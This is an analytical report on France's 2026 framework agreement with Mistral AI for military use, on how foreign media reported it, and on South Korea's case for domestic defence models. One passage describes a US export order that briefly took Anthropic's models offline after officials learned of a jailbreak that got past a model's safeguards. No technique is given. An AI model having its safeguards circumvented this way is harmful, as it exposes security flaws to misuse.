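# Foreign reaction to France's military AI agreement with Mistral, and South Korea's case for domestic defence models

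## What France agreed with Mistral

On 8 January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces (Ministère des Armées) announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops artificial intelligence models. The agreement lets the French forces, and several public research bodies attached to the ministry, use Mistral's models, software and services. Mistral's main products are large language models (LLMs), which read and write text. An LLM is one kind of foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. News of the agreement spread well beyond France, and commentators in South Korea used it to argue that their forces should have domestic models.

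Much of the interest concerned the word "sovereign". Strictly, sovereign AI is AI that a state can run, change and keep running without the consent of another state or a foreign company. French officials use the word more loosely. A September 2025 headline on the Ministère des Armées website quotes Bertrand Rondepierre, the head of the ministry's AI agency, as saying that sovereignty in AI "means mastering the technologies". In a June 2026 press release, the ministry calls for sovereignty in the design and operation of systems and for control over "the dependencies to which it consents" (reprinted by AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence staff, as *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). That wording allows foreign parts, provided France has chosen them knowingly.

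### The terms

The ministry notified the contract on 16 December 2025, about three weeks before announcing it, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, which cites the ministry's press release of 8 January. In French public purchasing, the buyer notifies a contract by sending the supplier the signed copy, which brings it into force. Army Recognition gives the term as three years, so the agreement would run to December 2028 if the term began at notification.

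Reuters reported on the day of the announcement that the agreement is open to the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated public bodies such as the atomic energy commission (CEA), the aerospace research office (ONERA) and the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service (SHOM) (Marchandon, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The CEA's work includes designing France's nuclear warheads, and SHOM charts the seabed. Defense Mirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* adds that users gain access to Mistral's scientists and engineers as well as its products, which matters for work that the standard products do not cover.

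A framework agreement is a contract that fixes the supplier, the kind of product or service, and the general terms for a period, during which the buyer places separate orders. When a need arises, the buyer signs a follow-on contract if some details are still open, or sends a purchase order if the framework already fixes them. The Ministère des Armées handles these two steps as separate legal acts. Its *Décision n° 2025_D_1183 /ARM/EMA/SCA/PFC PARIS* (2025), from one of its Paris purchasing offices, lists which officials may sign contracts, including follow-on contracts under a framework, and which may sign the acts that carry a contract out. The decision does not concern Mistral, but it shows the ministry's usual procedure.

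Unless a framework agreement sets a guaranteed minimum, the buyer does not have to order anything. The January announcement therefore established that French units could obtain Mistral's products through a short process, but not that any unit had done so. Army Recognition's headline that France already "deploys" Mistral across the military goes further than the facts in its article support.

Before the framework agreement, on 4 March 2025, Rondepierre and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist and co-founder, signed a memorandum of understanding at the opening of a research centre on the campus of the École polytechnique, south of Paris. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes two strands of work. One was joint research on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), robotics,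 automation, and models small enough to run inside a piece of equipment. The other was turning "certain products" into finished tools for French defence. The release refers to a "future partnership" and mentions no purchases; the later framework agreement provided the means to buy. The research continued alongside that agreement, and in April 2026 Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) listed the same four themes almost word for word.

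### AMIAD

The ministry's AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), oversees the agreement. A decree of April 2024 created the agency with effect from 1 May that year and attached it directly to the minister, according to an internal instruction from the Ministère des Armées (2024). Its two main sites are in Bruz, in Brittany, and Palaiseau, where the École polytechnique is located.

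Rondepierre explained the agency's approach to members of parliament at a public hearing on 29 January 2025, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). AMIAD then had 105 staff at Bruz and was aiming for 300 experts in 2026. Rondepierre said the ministry had tended to contract such work out for decades and now wanted its own people who could build AI products. The agency would build some products itself, commission others and develop others jointly with companies, because the ministry's confidential data cannot circulate freely. Rondepierre saw no reason to use the agency's own teams where a company offered the right quality at the right price and on time.

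According to Rondepierre, Mistral met that test because it had French roots and an international reputation. Working for the armed forces would also help the company by showing other customers that it was serious, and by giving it problems few of them could offer, such as hyperspectral imagery, which records many more bands of light than a normal camera. Rondepierre did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company because that would pull it away from its main business.

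Limited computing power was another reason for the ministry to start from someone else's model. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD would have to use all of its current computer's capacity to retrain a foundation model, such as an LLM, for defence needs within a reasonable time.

AMIAD does not run all French military AI. AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* credits it with supervising and coordinating every defence AI project in the ministry, but Rondepierre said at the hearing that a large part of the €1.8 billion the minister had announced for AI stayed with programmes under the arms procurement directorate (DGA), including one for a combat drone.

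### One document, step by step

In a LinkedIn statement that Marchandon quotes, Mistral said that its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defence data. To illustrate both promises, suppose a staff officer has a forty-page report on vehicle maintenance, partly scanned, and wants a one-page summary for a commander.

Before the officer can use the model, the ministry needs a copy of it. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download, and licenses others to paying customers. Technicians copy the weights to servers that the ministry controls and install the software that runs them. Running a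 model on the customer's own computers instead of the supplier's is called on-premises deployment. In May 2026, Airbus bought licences that similarly allow it to install Mistral's models on its own premises or in "trusted clouds" (Airbus, 2026).

The officer now uploads the report through a page on the internal network and types a request for a summary. One program turns the scanned pages into text, and another splits the text and the request into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number. The server then puts these numbers through a long series of multiplications with the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete and can be sent to the officer's screen. This process doesn't change the weights, so the model has not learned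 the report, although the server may keep a log of it.

What Mistral can see depends on where the model runs. If the officer used a service on Mistral's computers, the report would be sent there, and the company could in principle read it. If the model runs on the ministry's own servers, the report stays inside, and Mistral learns only what the ministry passes on, such as a description of a fault, or what its engineers see if the ministry brings them on site. The strictest arrangement is a machine with no outside connection. When the Ministère des Armées ordered its classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, it said the machine would have no internet connection and would be maintained by French citizens with security clearance. "France's own infrastructure" could mean Asgard, servers on the ministry's everyday network, or a private cloud, and a supplier's possible access differs between them.

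Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of data, does alter the weights. A model fine-tuned on enough maintenance reports would use the army's abbreviations and the layout its commanders expect. But models can repeat fragments of their training data, so weights trained on secret documents need the same protection as the documents. If Mistral's engineers do the training, they need either clearance and a desk inside the ministry or data that is safe to hand over. Rondepierre had warned deputies of a more basic difficulty, which is that intelligence, tactical and logistics data sit in separate stores with different classifications, under rules the ministry had devised for paper in safes.

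On-premises deployment gives a state a good part of sovereignty in the strict sense, because the supplier cannot switch off a copy on a disconnected machine. Changing the model is harder, because it takes skilled staff, a licence that allows changes, and computers, which come partly from American firms.

### What the forces use

The ministry began gradually opening its own generative AI service, GenIAl.intradef, to staff in December 2024, a year before the framework agreement with Mistral. The service is named after Intradef, the ministry's internal network. A press release of 12 February 2025 lists its first functions as a chatbot that answers questions and helps with drafting, a summariser, a translator, a speech-to-text tool and a tool that reads text in images (Ministère des Armées, 2025). A data and AI team in the ministry's administrative secretariat built the platform with the general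 staff and the DGA. It runs on computing capacity that the ministry bought and installed on Intradef.

GenIAl had more than 100,000 users by April 2026, according to *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary by Marine Ourahli and Maÿlis Mennesson for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Ourahli and Mennesson do not say how often these people use it, so the figure is better evidence of access than of regular use.

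It is uncertain whether GenIAl runs on a Mistral model. Ministère des Armées staff who described the launch did not name the company. *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), an entry in the Bibliothèque des initiatives, a government catalogue of public-service projects, attributes the first chatbot model to AMIAD and calls it "coloured" for the ministry, meaning that it handles military vocabulary better. That sounds like fine-tuning of an existing model. Mistral would be an obvious candidate, since Rondepierre was already speaking of a partnership with it in January 2025, but the description would also fit an open-weight model from another developer. RSIS discusses France's preference for Mistral immediately before GenIAl without connecting the two, so a quick reader could easily assume that GenIAl uses Mistral. The figure of 100,000 users is therefore not a measure of how widely the forces use Mistral.

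Better evidence came on 31 October 2026, when the French technology site Numerama published an interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director. In *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, Thierry (2026) says the partnership with Mistral will be used for drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions, and the robotic unit Pendragon. Contract drafting is office work that any large company might give to a model. Planning a naval mission is part of conducting operations, though people have time to check the result. Pendragon is AMIAD's project for a combat unit of autonomous robots. Thierry describes Mistral's part in it with the verb *piloter*, which can mean either steering a machine or managing a project, and the difference is large when the machines are meant for combat. Mistral also has a part in Arcadia, a command and control programme with the manufacturers Thales and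 Safran. Paris failed to win European funding for Arcadia, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

These uses go further than early reports guessed. Army Recognition expected the army to translate manuals, search maintenance libraries and draft briefings, and saw the agreement's value in faster staff work "rather than automating lethal action". It said it had inferred these army uses from Mistral's catalogue. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* gave a similar list that included logistics, intelligence analysis and simulation, and neither list mentioned a robotic combat unit.

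### What France has not published

The ministry did not disclose the contract's value. The accounts by Marchandon and Army Recognition do not specify a minimum or maximum for orders, the models the agreement covers, or the terms on which France may keep using the weights after three years. The state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts (2026) gave slightly more detail when it announced its own arrangement with Mistral in May 2026, saying that its framework had two lots, one for generative AI and one for computing capacity, and that 19 subsidiaries had joined the purchase.

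Outsiders may find later purchases harder to follow. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. Vautrin said this could cut delays from months to weeks, and put AMIAD in charge of applying it. The ministry's definition, in the release that AASSDN reprinted, covers AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. This would include software for an armed robot, but apparently not a tool for summarising maintenance reports.

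No limits on use appear in the reports of the January announcement either. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has suggested that the company would not want to impose any. In an AFP report that Space War carried in May 2026, he distanced himself from "ideologues" who would have developers decide what armed forces may do, and promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". He said Mistral's responsibility was to choose whom it worked with. These were remarks to a news agency, and the contract may contain restrictions that neither party has mentioned.

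## How the news was reported abroad

Foreign coverage of the agreement came in two waves. The first began on 8 January 2026 with a short Reuters report and lasted a few days. The second came in March, after Army Recognition, a defence news site based in Belgium, published a longer article that cited the French ministry's release. Most of the coverage in both waves repeated earlier reports. Writers who added details seem to have taken them from older news about Mistral or the company's catalogue, or to have inferred them, and some of these details were wrong.

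### The Reuters report

Writing from Gdansk, Leo Marchandon of Reuters reported the announcement in six sentences. He covered the award, the bodies that may use Mistral's products, AMIAD's role as overseer, Mistral's LinkedIn statement and the cooperation agreement of March 2025. He also quoted Rondepierre as saying that with Mistral's technology "we consolidate our position and prepare the armed forces for future challenges". Marchandon seems to have worked from written statements by the two parties. The report gives no price or duration and includes no comment from anyone outside the ministry and the company.

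The Reuters report does not contain the word "sovereign" either, though most later writers presented the agreement as a story about sovereignty. Its nearest phrase is Mistral's promise of "full control over critical data and technologies".

Other outlets pay to publish text from Reuters, a news agency, and often run it unchanged. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran this six-sentence report in full. A radio-station website posted Marchandon's text at 8:44 on the morning of the announcement, and WMBD, a station in Illinois, and Inside Telecom, a trade site, also carried it. None of them added anything. The report's appearance in Malaysia and Illinois shows how widely Reuters is republished, but not whether editors there were interested in French military purchasing.

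### The trade press in January

TechRepublic, an American site for technology professionals, published a much longer article on 9 January. It kept the term "framework agreement" and explained it well. Much of the rest is background on Mistral, including a contract with the bank HSBC, an alliance with the German defence company Helsing and work for a Singaporean government technology agency. The article also describes a Franco-German plan to bring AI into public administration between 2026 and 2030 with Mistral and the German software company SAP. That plan is civilian and separate from the military agreement, but TechRepublic expected it to produce "binding framework agreements" by mid-2026, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

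TechRepublic also contrasted Mistral with its American competitors. It wrote that OpenAI and Google "lock their AI models behind proprietary APIs", meaning that customers send requests to a model they cannot download, while Mistral releases its weights under a permissive licence. This overstates the difference, because Mistral licenses some of its models commercially, and both OpenAI and Google had released open-weight models by then. The article also does not identify the models that France will use, so the ministry may well be running some that are not open.

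The shorter trade reports omitted more than they added. Defense Mirror, on 10 January, left out AMIAD, the names of the research bodies and the words "framework agreement", calling the agreement a "collaboration" and a "partnership". Leaving out "framework" changes the meaning, because a partnership sounds like work already in progress. Defense Mirror did add that France would have access to Mistral's scientists and engineers. The Defense Post's *Mistral AI Arms France With Advanced AI for Defense Ops*, a notice of a few lines, mentions access to the company's "expertise". Neither detail is in the Reuters text, so both outlets probably looked at Mistral's own statement, which Marchandon had quoted only in part.

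Defense Mirror credited its picture to Generation Digital, a technology vendor that had retold the Reuters report on its blog the day before. Generation Digital's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement* changed Reuters' "AI models" to "generative AI models" and said the agreement reinforced "sovereign AI control". Both changes are reasonable guesses about a company that mainly sells language models, but they appear in a text that names Reuters as its source.

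The Indian technology site Analytics Insight published an undated article by Antara, *Mistral AI Signs Defense Deal with France*. It probably also drew on the January reports, since it dates the agreement to January 2026 and gives no duration. Antara linked the news to a European "backlash" against OpenAI over data governance and regulatory compliance, and wrote that European officials had "expressed confusion" about how large models handle sensitive information, but did not name an official or describe an incident. The article ends by calling for strong human supervision of military AI, but does not discuss what supervision France has arranged.

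News outlets gave different accounts of Mistral's promise to use "France's own infrastructure". TechRepublic reported that, according to Mistral, the products would run entirely on French systems "rather than on foreign or commercial cloud platforms", but the company's words it quoted do not rule out any type of cloud. Antara reported that the systems would run only on infrastructure maintained by "French and European authorities", and concluded that this guaranteed government control over all classified material. In March, Army Recognition listed private cloud among the options. A private cloud is computing capacity reserved for one customer, and it can be located in a commercial provider's data centre. Only the ministry and Mistral know which account is closest to the contract.

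### The second wave

Army Recognition's article is undated, but two blogs reposted its opening in March 2026. Army Recognition gave the contract's term and notification date, which Reuters had not included, and noted that the value was undisclosed. As background on French spending, it reported that the ministry's March 2024 AI strategy came with €130 million in that year's budget. That sum was due to double by the end of the current military programming law, which sets French defence spending for several years.

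Army Recognition argued for the agreement as well as describing it, writing that relying on foreign models would be risky because American cloud and data laws can apply outside the United States. It said a domestic supplier gives France more control over data and how the models behave, and that the missing price "matters less than the institutional signal" that France wants its own AI industry inside defence planning. The article also warned of hallucination (plausible but false output), bias, contaminated data and cyberattack, and called for security accreditation and human checks. It explained that this Mistral was not the French anti-aircraft missile of the same name.

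Army Recognition had listed likely army uses of Mistral's tools, but it labelled the list an inference and wrote only that soldiers "could" use the tools in these ways. On 31 March, Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) presented almost the same list as fact, in almost the same order, under the words "applications include". It also said that the aerospace office ONERA and the CEA "will apply" AI, whereas Army Recognition had written that ONERA "can use" it in its research.

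Tech Newsday, a Canadian site, attributes to the ministry the goal of speeding up staff work and decisions through on-premises and private cloud systems. In Army Recognition's article, that description is the outlet's own. Tech Newsday does not mention Army Recognition, and its readers would reasonably believe that the French government had announced these uses. The site also leaves out that the price was secret and that the technology had known weaknesses.

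Reports in both waves also missed the ministry's joint research with Mistral on robotics, which had been public since March 2025. Tech Newsday even contrasted the contract's software with "weapon systems". This helps explain why Mistral's part in the combat robot project Pendragon seems so different from the work described in the early coverage.

### A valuation reported as a price

France did not publish the contract's value. The site WebProNews called the agreement a "$14B AI deal" in a headline, but the article itself gave $14 billion as Mistral's valuation.

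The figure goes back to September 2025, three months before the ministry notified the contract. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) records that investors put €1.7 billion into the company at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. That valuation includes the new cash, so the investors valued Mistral at €10 billion before they paid in.

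Nobody paid Mistral the full amount of its valuation, which is what all its shares would be worth at the price ASML paid for some of them. ASML, a Dutch chip equipment maker, paid €1.3 billion for a stake of around 11%, according to *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor*, a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. At that price, the whole company is worth 1.3 ÷ 0.11, or about €11.8 billion, which matches the official figure after allowing for rounding in the percentage.

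The same report gives the €1.7 billion as $2 billion, which implies about $1.18 to the euro. At that rate, €11.7 billion is $13.8 billion, which rounds to $14 billion. TechRepublic used the rounded figure correctly in January, writing near the end of its article that Mistral "has an impressive valuation of $14 billion". The WebProNews headline could have resulted from a writer taking this background figure and putting it next to the word "deal".

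TechRepublic came close to a similar error when it described Mistral's "alliance with German defense startup Helsing, valued at €5 billion". The sum is almost certainly Helsing's valuation, but the phrase can also be read as giving the value of the alliance.

A comparison with French spending would have exposed the mistake. Spread over three years, €11.7 billion is €3.9 billion a year, 30 times the €130 million that the ministry's AI strategy received in 2024. In the same month, on 10 December 2025, Airbus (2025) announced a framework contract from France's arms procurement directorate for building AI into weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. That contract, which also involves AMIAD, was worth "up to €50 million". The supposed price of the Mistral agreement was 234 times as high. The Airbus contract covers different work, so it can't be used to estimate what France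 will pay Mistral, but it shows the scale on which the ministry was buying AI.

The figure in the headline was Mistral's valuation, not the price of the contract, and it is now out of date. In September 2026 the company raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. That is more than €9 billion above the headline figure, though the contract's terms have not changed.

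### Repetition and reaction

The table compares eight reports. It counts the Reuters text once, however many sites reprinted it, and leaves out the WebProNews article.

| Report | Country | Date | What it added | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchandon, Reuters | United Kingdom | 8 January 2026 | The award, the eligible bodies, Mistral's statement | Control of data |
| TechRepublic | United States | 9 January 2026 | Mistral's valuation, the plan with SAP | Sovereignty, rivalry with US companies, briefly ethics |
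| Defense Mirror | Not stated | 10 January 2026 | Access to Mistral's scientists and engineers | French autonomy |
| The Defense Post | Not stated | Undated | Access to "expertise" | Military capability |
| Antara, Analytics Insight | India | Undated | European criticism of OpenAI | Sovereignty, rivalry with US companies, human supervision |
| Army Recognition | Belgium | By March 2026 | Three-year term, notification date, undisclosed value | Military efficiency, sovereignty |
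| Tech Newsday | Canada | 31 March 2026 | Nothing | Military efficiency |
| Razomua.media | Ukraine | Undated | No announced independent audit, possible effect on Ukraine | Sovereignty, rivalry with US companies, accountability |

None of the eight reports contains independent comment on this agreement, meaning a view from a named person or organisation other than the ministry and Mistral. TechRepublic comes closest, but it does not name the "defence analysts" it cites, and their remarks concern military AI in general. If a publication's own judgement also counts, four of the eight qualify: TechRepublic, Antara's article, Army Recognition and the Ukrainian site. The other four pass on what the two parties or another outlet had already published.

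Razomua.media's *French Army Signs Contract With Mistral AI* is the only one of the eight to criticise a specific part of the agreement. It gives the three-year term and the December date, so it probably belongs to the second wave. The article points out that France announced no mechanism for an independent audit of the results, and concludes that AMIAD will judge the success of a contract it coordinates. The first point is fair, but the conclusion goes too far, since parliament and the French court of auditors can examine the ministry's programmes whether or not a contract provides for it.

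Razomua.media was also the only outlet to ask what the agreement might mean for its own country. France supplies Ukraine with weapons and intelligence, so if AI helped French analysts work faster, Ukraine might receive that intelligence sooner. The article presents this as a possibility, but it is less careful elsewhere. It opens by describing a corporal who spends hours on each intelligence report. It then says Mistral "promises to reduce that to minutes", but neither company statement quoted by other outlets contains that promise. It includes analysing satellite images and intercepted communications in the contract's main task, although the ministry had not published a list of tasks. It also says France chose Mistral over OpenAI or Google. That may be a fair summary of French policy, but none of the eight reports contains evidence that either American company competed for the contract.

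These eight reports are all in English, and none is from a German, Japanese or Chinese outlet or a British newspaper, so they do not show how the news was received in those countries. A larger sample might also have a different proportion of comment to repetition, because short rewrites of agency reports are easier to find than opinion pieces in other languages.

Fuller reactions appeared outside this group. The Austrian outlet Trending Topics discussed limits on military use, and in April RSIS treated the agreement as part of a wider French strategy. ZDNet Korea used the news to argue that South Korea's forces needed domestic models.

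## The South Korean argument for domestic military models

In January 2026 ZDNet Korea, a South Korean technology news site, used the French agreement to argue that South Korea should adopt domestic defence models faster to depend less on American technology. In November, the site's *프랑스, 국방 AI 자립 나선다* (Kim Dong-won, 김동원, 2026) compared France's plan for a military AI centre in Rennes with the new sites where South Korean forces and companies develop AI together.

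The argument for domestic military models needs four premises: that military data must stay under national control, that a foreign supplier or its government can withdraw a model, that South Korean models are good enough, and that delay is harmful. People in South Korean government, business and journalism put forward versions of all four during 2026, mostly without mentioning France. Some of these premises also support buying a foreign model.

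### Control of military data

The usual legal worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from an American provider even if the server is in another country. In Bizhankook's *A 33-Year-Old Startup Founder Next to Lee Jae-yong*, Lee Jung-woo, a former journalist who writes a column on European start-ups, says that once a defence company's design data goes through an American cloud service, it comes under American law without exception. That is too strong, since the authorities need a warrant or another legal order and a provider can contest some of these in court, but no armed force would want to rely on a foreign company's legal challenge to protect its plans.

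The law applies only to data that the provider holds or controls. An officer in Seoul who summarises a maintenance report with an American open-weight model on a closed military network, one not connected to the public internet, exposes less than a colleague who pastes the same report into a South Korean chatbot online. The first premise is therefore a good reason to deploy models on-premises, but a weak reason to prefer one trained in South Korea.

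Nationality matters more for fine-tuning, since South Korean engineers can get clearance to see real military documents more easily than foreigners. Engineers without access could train models on artificial documents instead. At a defence AI seminar on 15 July 2026, Yoo Jeong-sang of LG AI Research promoted a tool that generates such data for fields where real material is scarce or secret. Lee Na-yeon (이나연, 2026), in *국방 AI, 모델만으론 안 돼*, reports his claim that one expert can produce and check in 32 hours what 20 experts would need three months to make. That is 300 times less working time, assuming 160 working hours a month. The figure comes from the company selling the tool, and the users Yoo named, the food and drug safety ministry and the national pension service, were civilian. If the method does work for military data, foreign engineers could use it too, and South Korean suppliers would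 lose part of their advantage.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

An example of the second premise came five months after ZDNet Korea made its case. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

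The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had been widely available for less than a week. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected users because it is good at finding security flaws in software, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The government's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Its staff watched a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, and they found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard and probably rested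 on a misunderstanding.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter setting out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

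The South Korean government and several companies had joined Project Glasswing, an international group that uses Mythos to find and repair security flaws, and the order cut off their access to the model. Two days later, officials in Seoul were still trying to find out what had happened, Choi Hye-rim (최혜림, 2026) reported in *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄*.

On 14 June, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026), a Korea Times article, reported calls for South Korea to develop its own foundation model and use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage. The same day, ZDNet Korea ran *미 정부가 끈 세계최강 AI* (안, 2026), a column about South Korea's alternatives by Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University. Ahn opened with the Power Macintosh G4, an Apple desktop computer that American export law classed as a weapon in 1999 because it could perform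 a billion calculations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed that threshold, so the comparison also suggests that controls on a particular model may not matter for long.

By 19 June, Yoo Seon-hee (유선희, 2026), in *美가 끊자 흔들린 AI 생태계*, described growing support for sovereign AI. The next day Yoon Jeong-min (윤정민, 2026), in *미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락*, reported that South Korean security firms were alarmed and interested in building their own "AI shield". In a companion article, Sim Ji-hye (심지혜, 2026), in *AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지*, quoted the deputy prime minister and science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that a country without its own AI ends up depending on someone else. Sim connected this remark with the new restrictions, but Bae mentions neither Anthropic nor the United States in the quoted words. Reporters, a columnist and the security industry clearly cited the order, but their main concerns were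 cyber defence and business, so applying the lesson to the armed forces is a further step.

That step is reasonable for any model that runs on the supplier's computers. The order took effect within hours and made no exception for allies, and American organisations could regain access before foreign ones could. A military that relied on such a service for planning could have lost it during a crisis.

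The order is weaker evidence against foreign models that run on-premises, out of Washington's reach. Their developers can still withhold new versions and set legal conditions. Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026), in *국산 AI 써도 기업에 종속?*, gives the example of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, which the Chinese company Baidu released in November under a licence that excludes South Korea from the permitted territory. The exclusion also covers models derived from it and their output. A contractor that hopes to export its products would have to comply with such a clause, even if an army might ignore it in an emergency.

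### Whether domestic models are good enough

The South Korean start-up Upstage has offered evidence for the third premise, and its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, has also criticised building models specially for defence. Kim spoke at the July seminar where Yoo presented LG's tool. The organisers, a research office at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses and a civic group for science policy, had chosen AI made for the military as the theme. Kim told about 200 people there that specialised models could set the country back.

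Kim cited the history of his own company, Upstage, according to Lee Na-yeon. After an early general model, Solar 10.7B, Upstage built versions for mathematics, law and commerce. Meanwhile, it fell behind Mistral, Meta's Llama and the Chinese company MiniMax on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Upstage then gave up the specialised versions and returned to general models such as Solar Open 2. Kim said the company had now begun to overtake Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere.

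If Kim is right, the premise seems fairly sound for office work. France considers Mistral good enough for its forces, so a South Korean model that does better on general tests should be able to summarise reports too. But Kim has models to sell, the article gives no scores, and a general index does not test whether a model understands South Korean military abbreviations or a badly scanned form. The premise seems doubtful for harder work. The government had joined Project Glasswing to use Mythos, which suggests it knew of no domestic equivalent for finding security flaws.

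Kim did not think South Korea had caught up either. He wanted it to build a model in the class of Mythos, which he put at more than ten trillion parameters (weights). His argument is about training a model on text it wrote itself. A weak model's text contains errors that the next version learns, so quality falls with each round, which researchers call model collapse. Kim argued that above some threshold of ability, the generated data is good enough that each round improves the model instead, and a company can release a better version every month. He calls a model that can do this "superintelligence", although others usually reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability. He asked the defence ministry to back the general model because every specialised model uses staff and computers that could have brought the general one closer to the threshold.

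Kim said this would take 10,000 graphics processors for a three-month training run (roughly 22 million processor-hours), 10 billion won (about €6 million) to recruit talent, and a copyright exemption for text and data mining. With these resources, he said, a self-improving model could be ready in three months.

His own evidence makes the forecast hard to believe. Lee Jung-woo's Bizhankook column says Mistral, one of the companies Kim says Upstage is passing, was preparing a data centre near Paris with about 14,000 of Nvidia's latest processors. A smaller number would not obviously bring South Korea to the level of Mythos. The model's size would also be a problem for military use. At one byte per weight, ten trillion weights take up ten terabytes. A headquarters would need dozens of large processors just to hold the model in memory, and a vehicle could not carry it.

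His warning about specialisation is more persuasive, but Upstage's fall in the rankings shows only what happens when a small company divides its effort among several products. It does not show that fine-tuning a copy of a finished general model for the army does any harm. France has taken roughly that route, and Rondepierre wanted to avoid pulling Mistral away from its main business. The French example therefore supports using a domestic general model in defence more than building a model only for soldiers, though "domestic defence models" could mean either.

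### The cost of delay

On 6 July 2026 Eugene Choi, the head of Shield AI's South Korean office, told a conference at the National Assembly that the battlefield was changing in real time and that the country had to act now. Ryu Eun-ju (류은주, 2026), in *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 '속도전'*, summed up the message in the headline as whoever integrates AI first takes the initiative. Two months later a manager from Konan Technology, a South Korean AI company, similarly argued that the forces cannot wait for a complete set of defence AI technology and should start with small missions to gain experience (Kim Dong-won, 김동원, 2026, *국방 AI, 기다릴수록 기회 놓친다*).

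Both men work for companies that would benefit from earlier orders. More importantly, Shield AI is American. If speed matters most, the forces should buy whatever works today, which may well be foreign. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 30 November, Shield offered to help South Korea secure "sovereignty" over its defence AI, with guaranteed ownership of the technology developed. The fourth premise supports a domestic purchase only if the third holds and a suitable South Korean product is ready.

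Other speakers doubted that models were what was delaying the forces. In June, Han Jeong-ho (한정호, 2026) reported in *국방 AI 풀스택 경쟁 시작됐다* the opposite order of priorities, in which the military would first combine its data, then build an operating platform and a secure system, and only then bring in the technology. Yoo of LG also said that a good model was only the starting point, because the forces still had to define the problem, prepare the data and manage the finished system. Rondepierre had described much the same obstacle in France.

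Haste is therefore a poor general rule. A language model can fall behind its competitors within months, while well-organised data and a secure network remain useful whichever model the forces choose. Delaying that preparatory work holds up every later project, but waiting a few months to choose a model may do little harm and could even bring a better one. The Konan manager's small missions are a sensible compromise, since a trial on one narrow task shows which data is missing before anyone signs a large contract.

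### Dependence on a domestic supplier

A South Korean model could count as sovereign AI in the strict sense and still leave the forces dependent on its maker. This is vendor lock-in, which means relying on one supplier because switching would cost too much. ZDNet Korea itself raised this objection on 5 December 2026, in Kim Dong-won's article on dependence and domestic AI. If only the company that built a system can maintain its software, cloud service and data tools, the military will have no one to maintain them when that company closes the business or ends support.

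The article centres on a proposal by Kim Pil-su, an executive at Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company. He wants the armed forces to aim for "sovereign tech", which he defines as control over a model and the software, cloud and data around it. He proposes a common platform on which many companies' products can run. If one company has to abandon a project, another should be able to move the data and restore the service. Smaller firms could also compete for one part of a system without having to build all of it.

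Suppose an army unit uses a South Korean tool to summarise maintenance reports. The army could replace the supplier fairly easily if the unit can export its reports in a common format, the program calls the model through a published interface, and the contract lets the army keep the fine-tuned weights. If the reports are stored in the supplier's own format and only its engineers know how the system's parts connect, the unit may have to start again, even though the supplier is South Korean.

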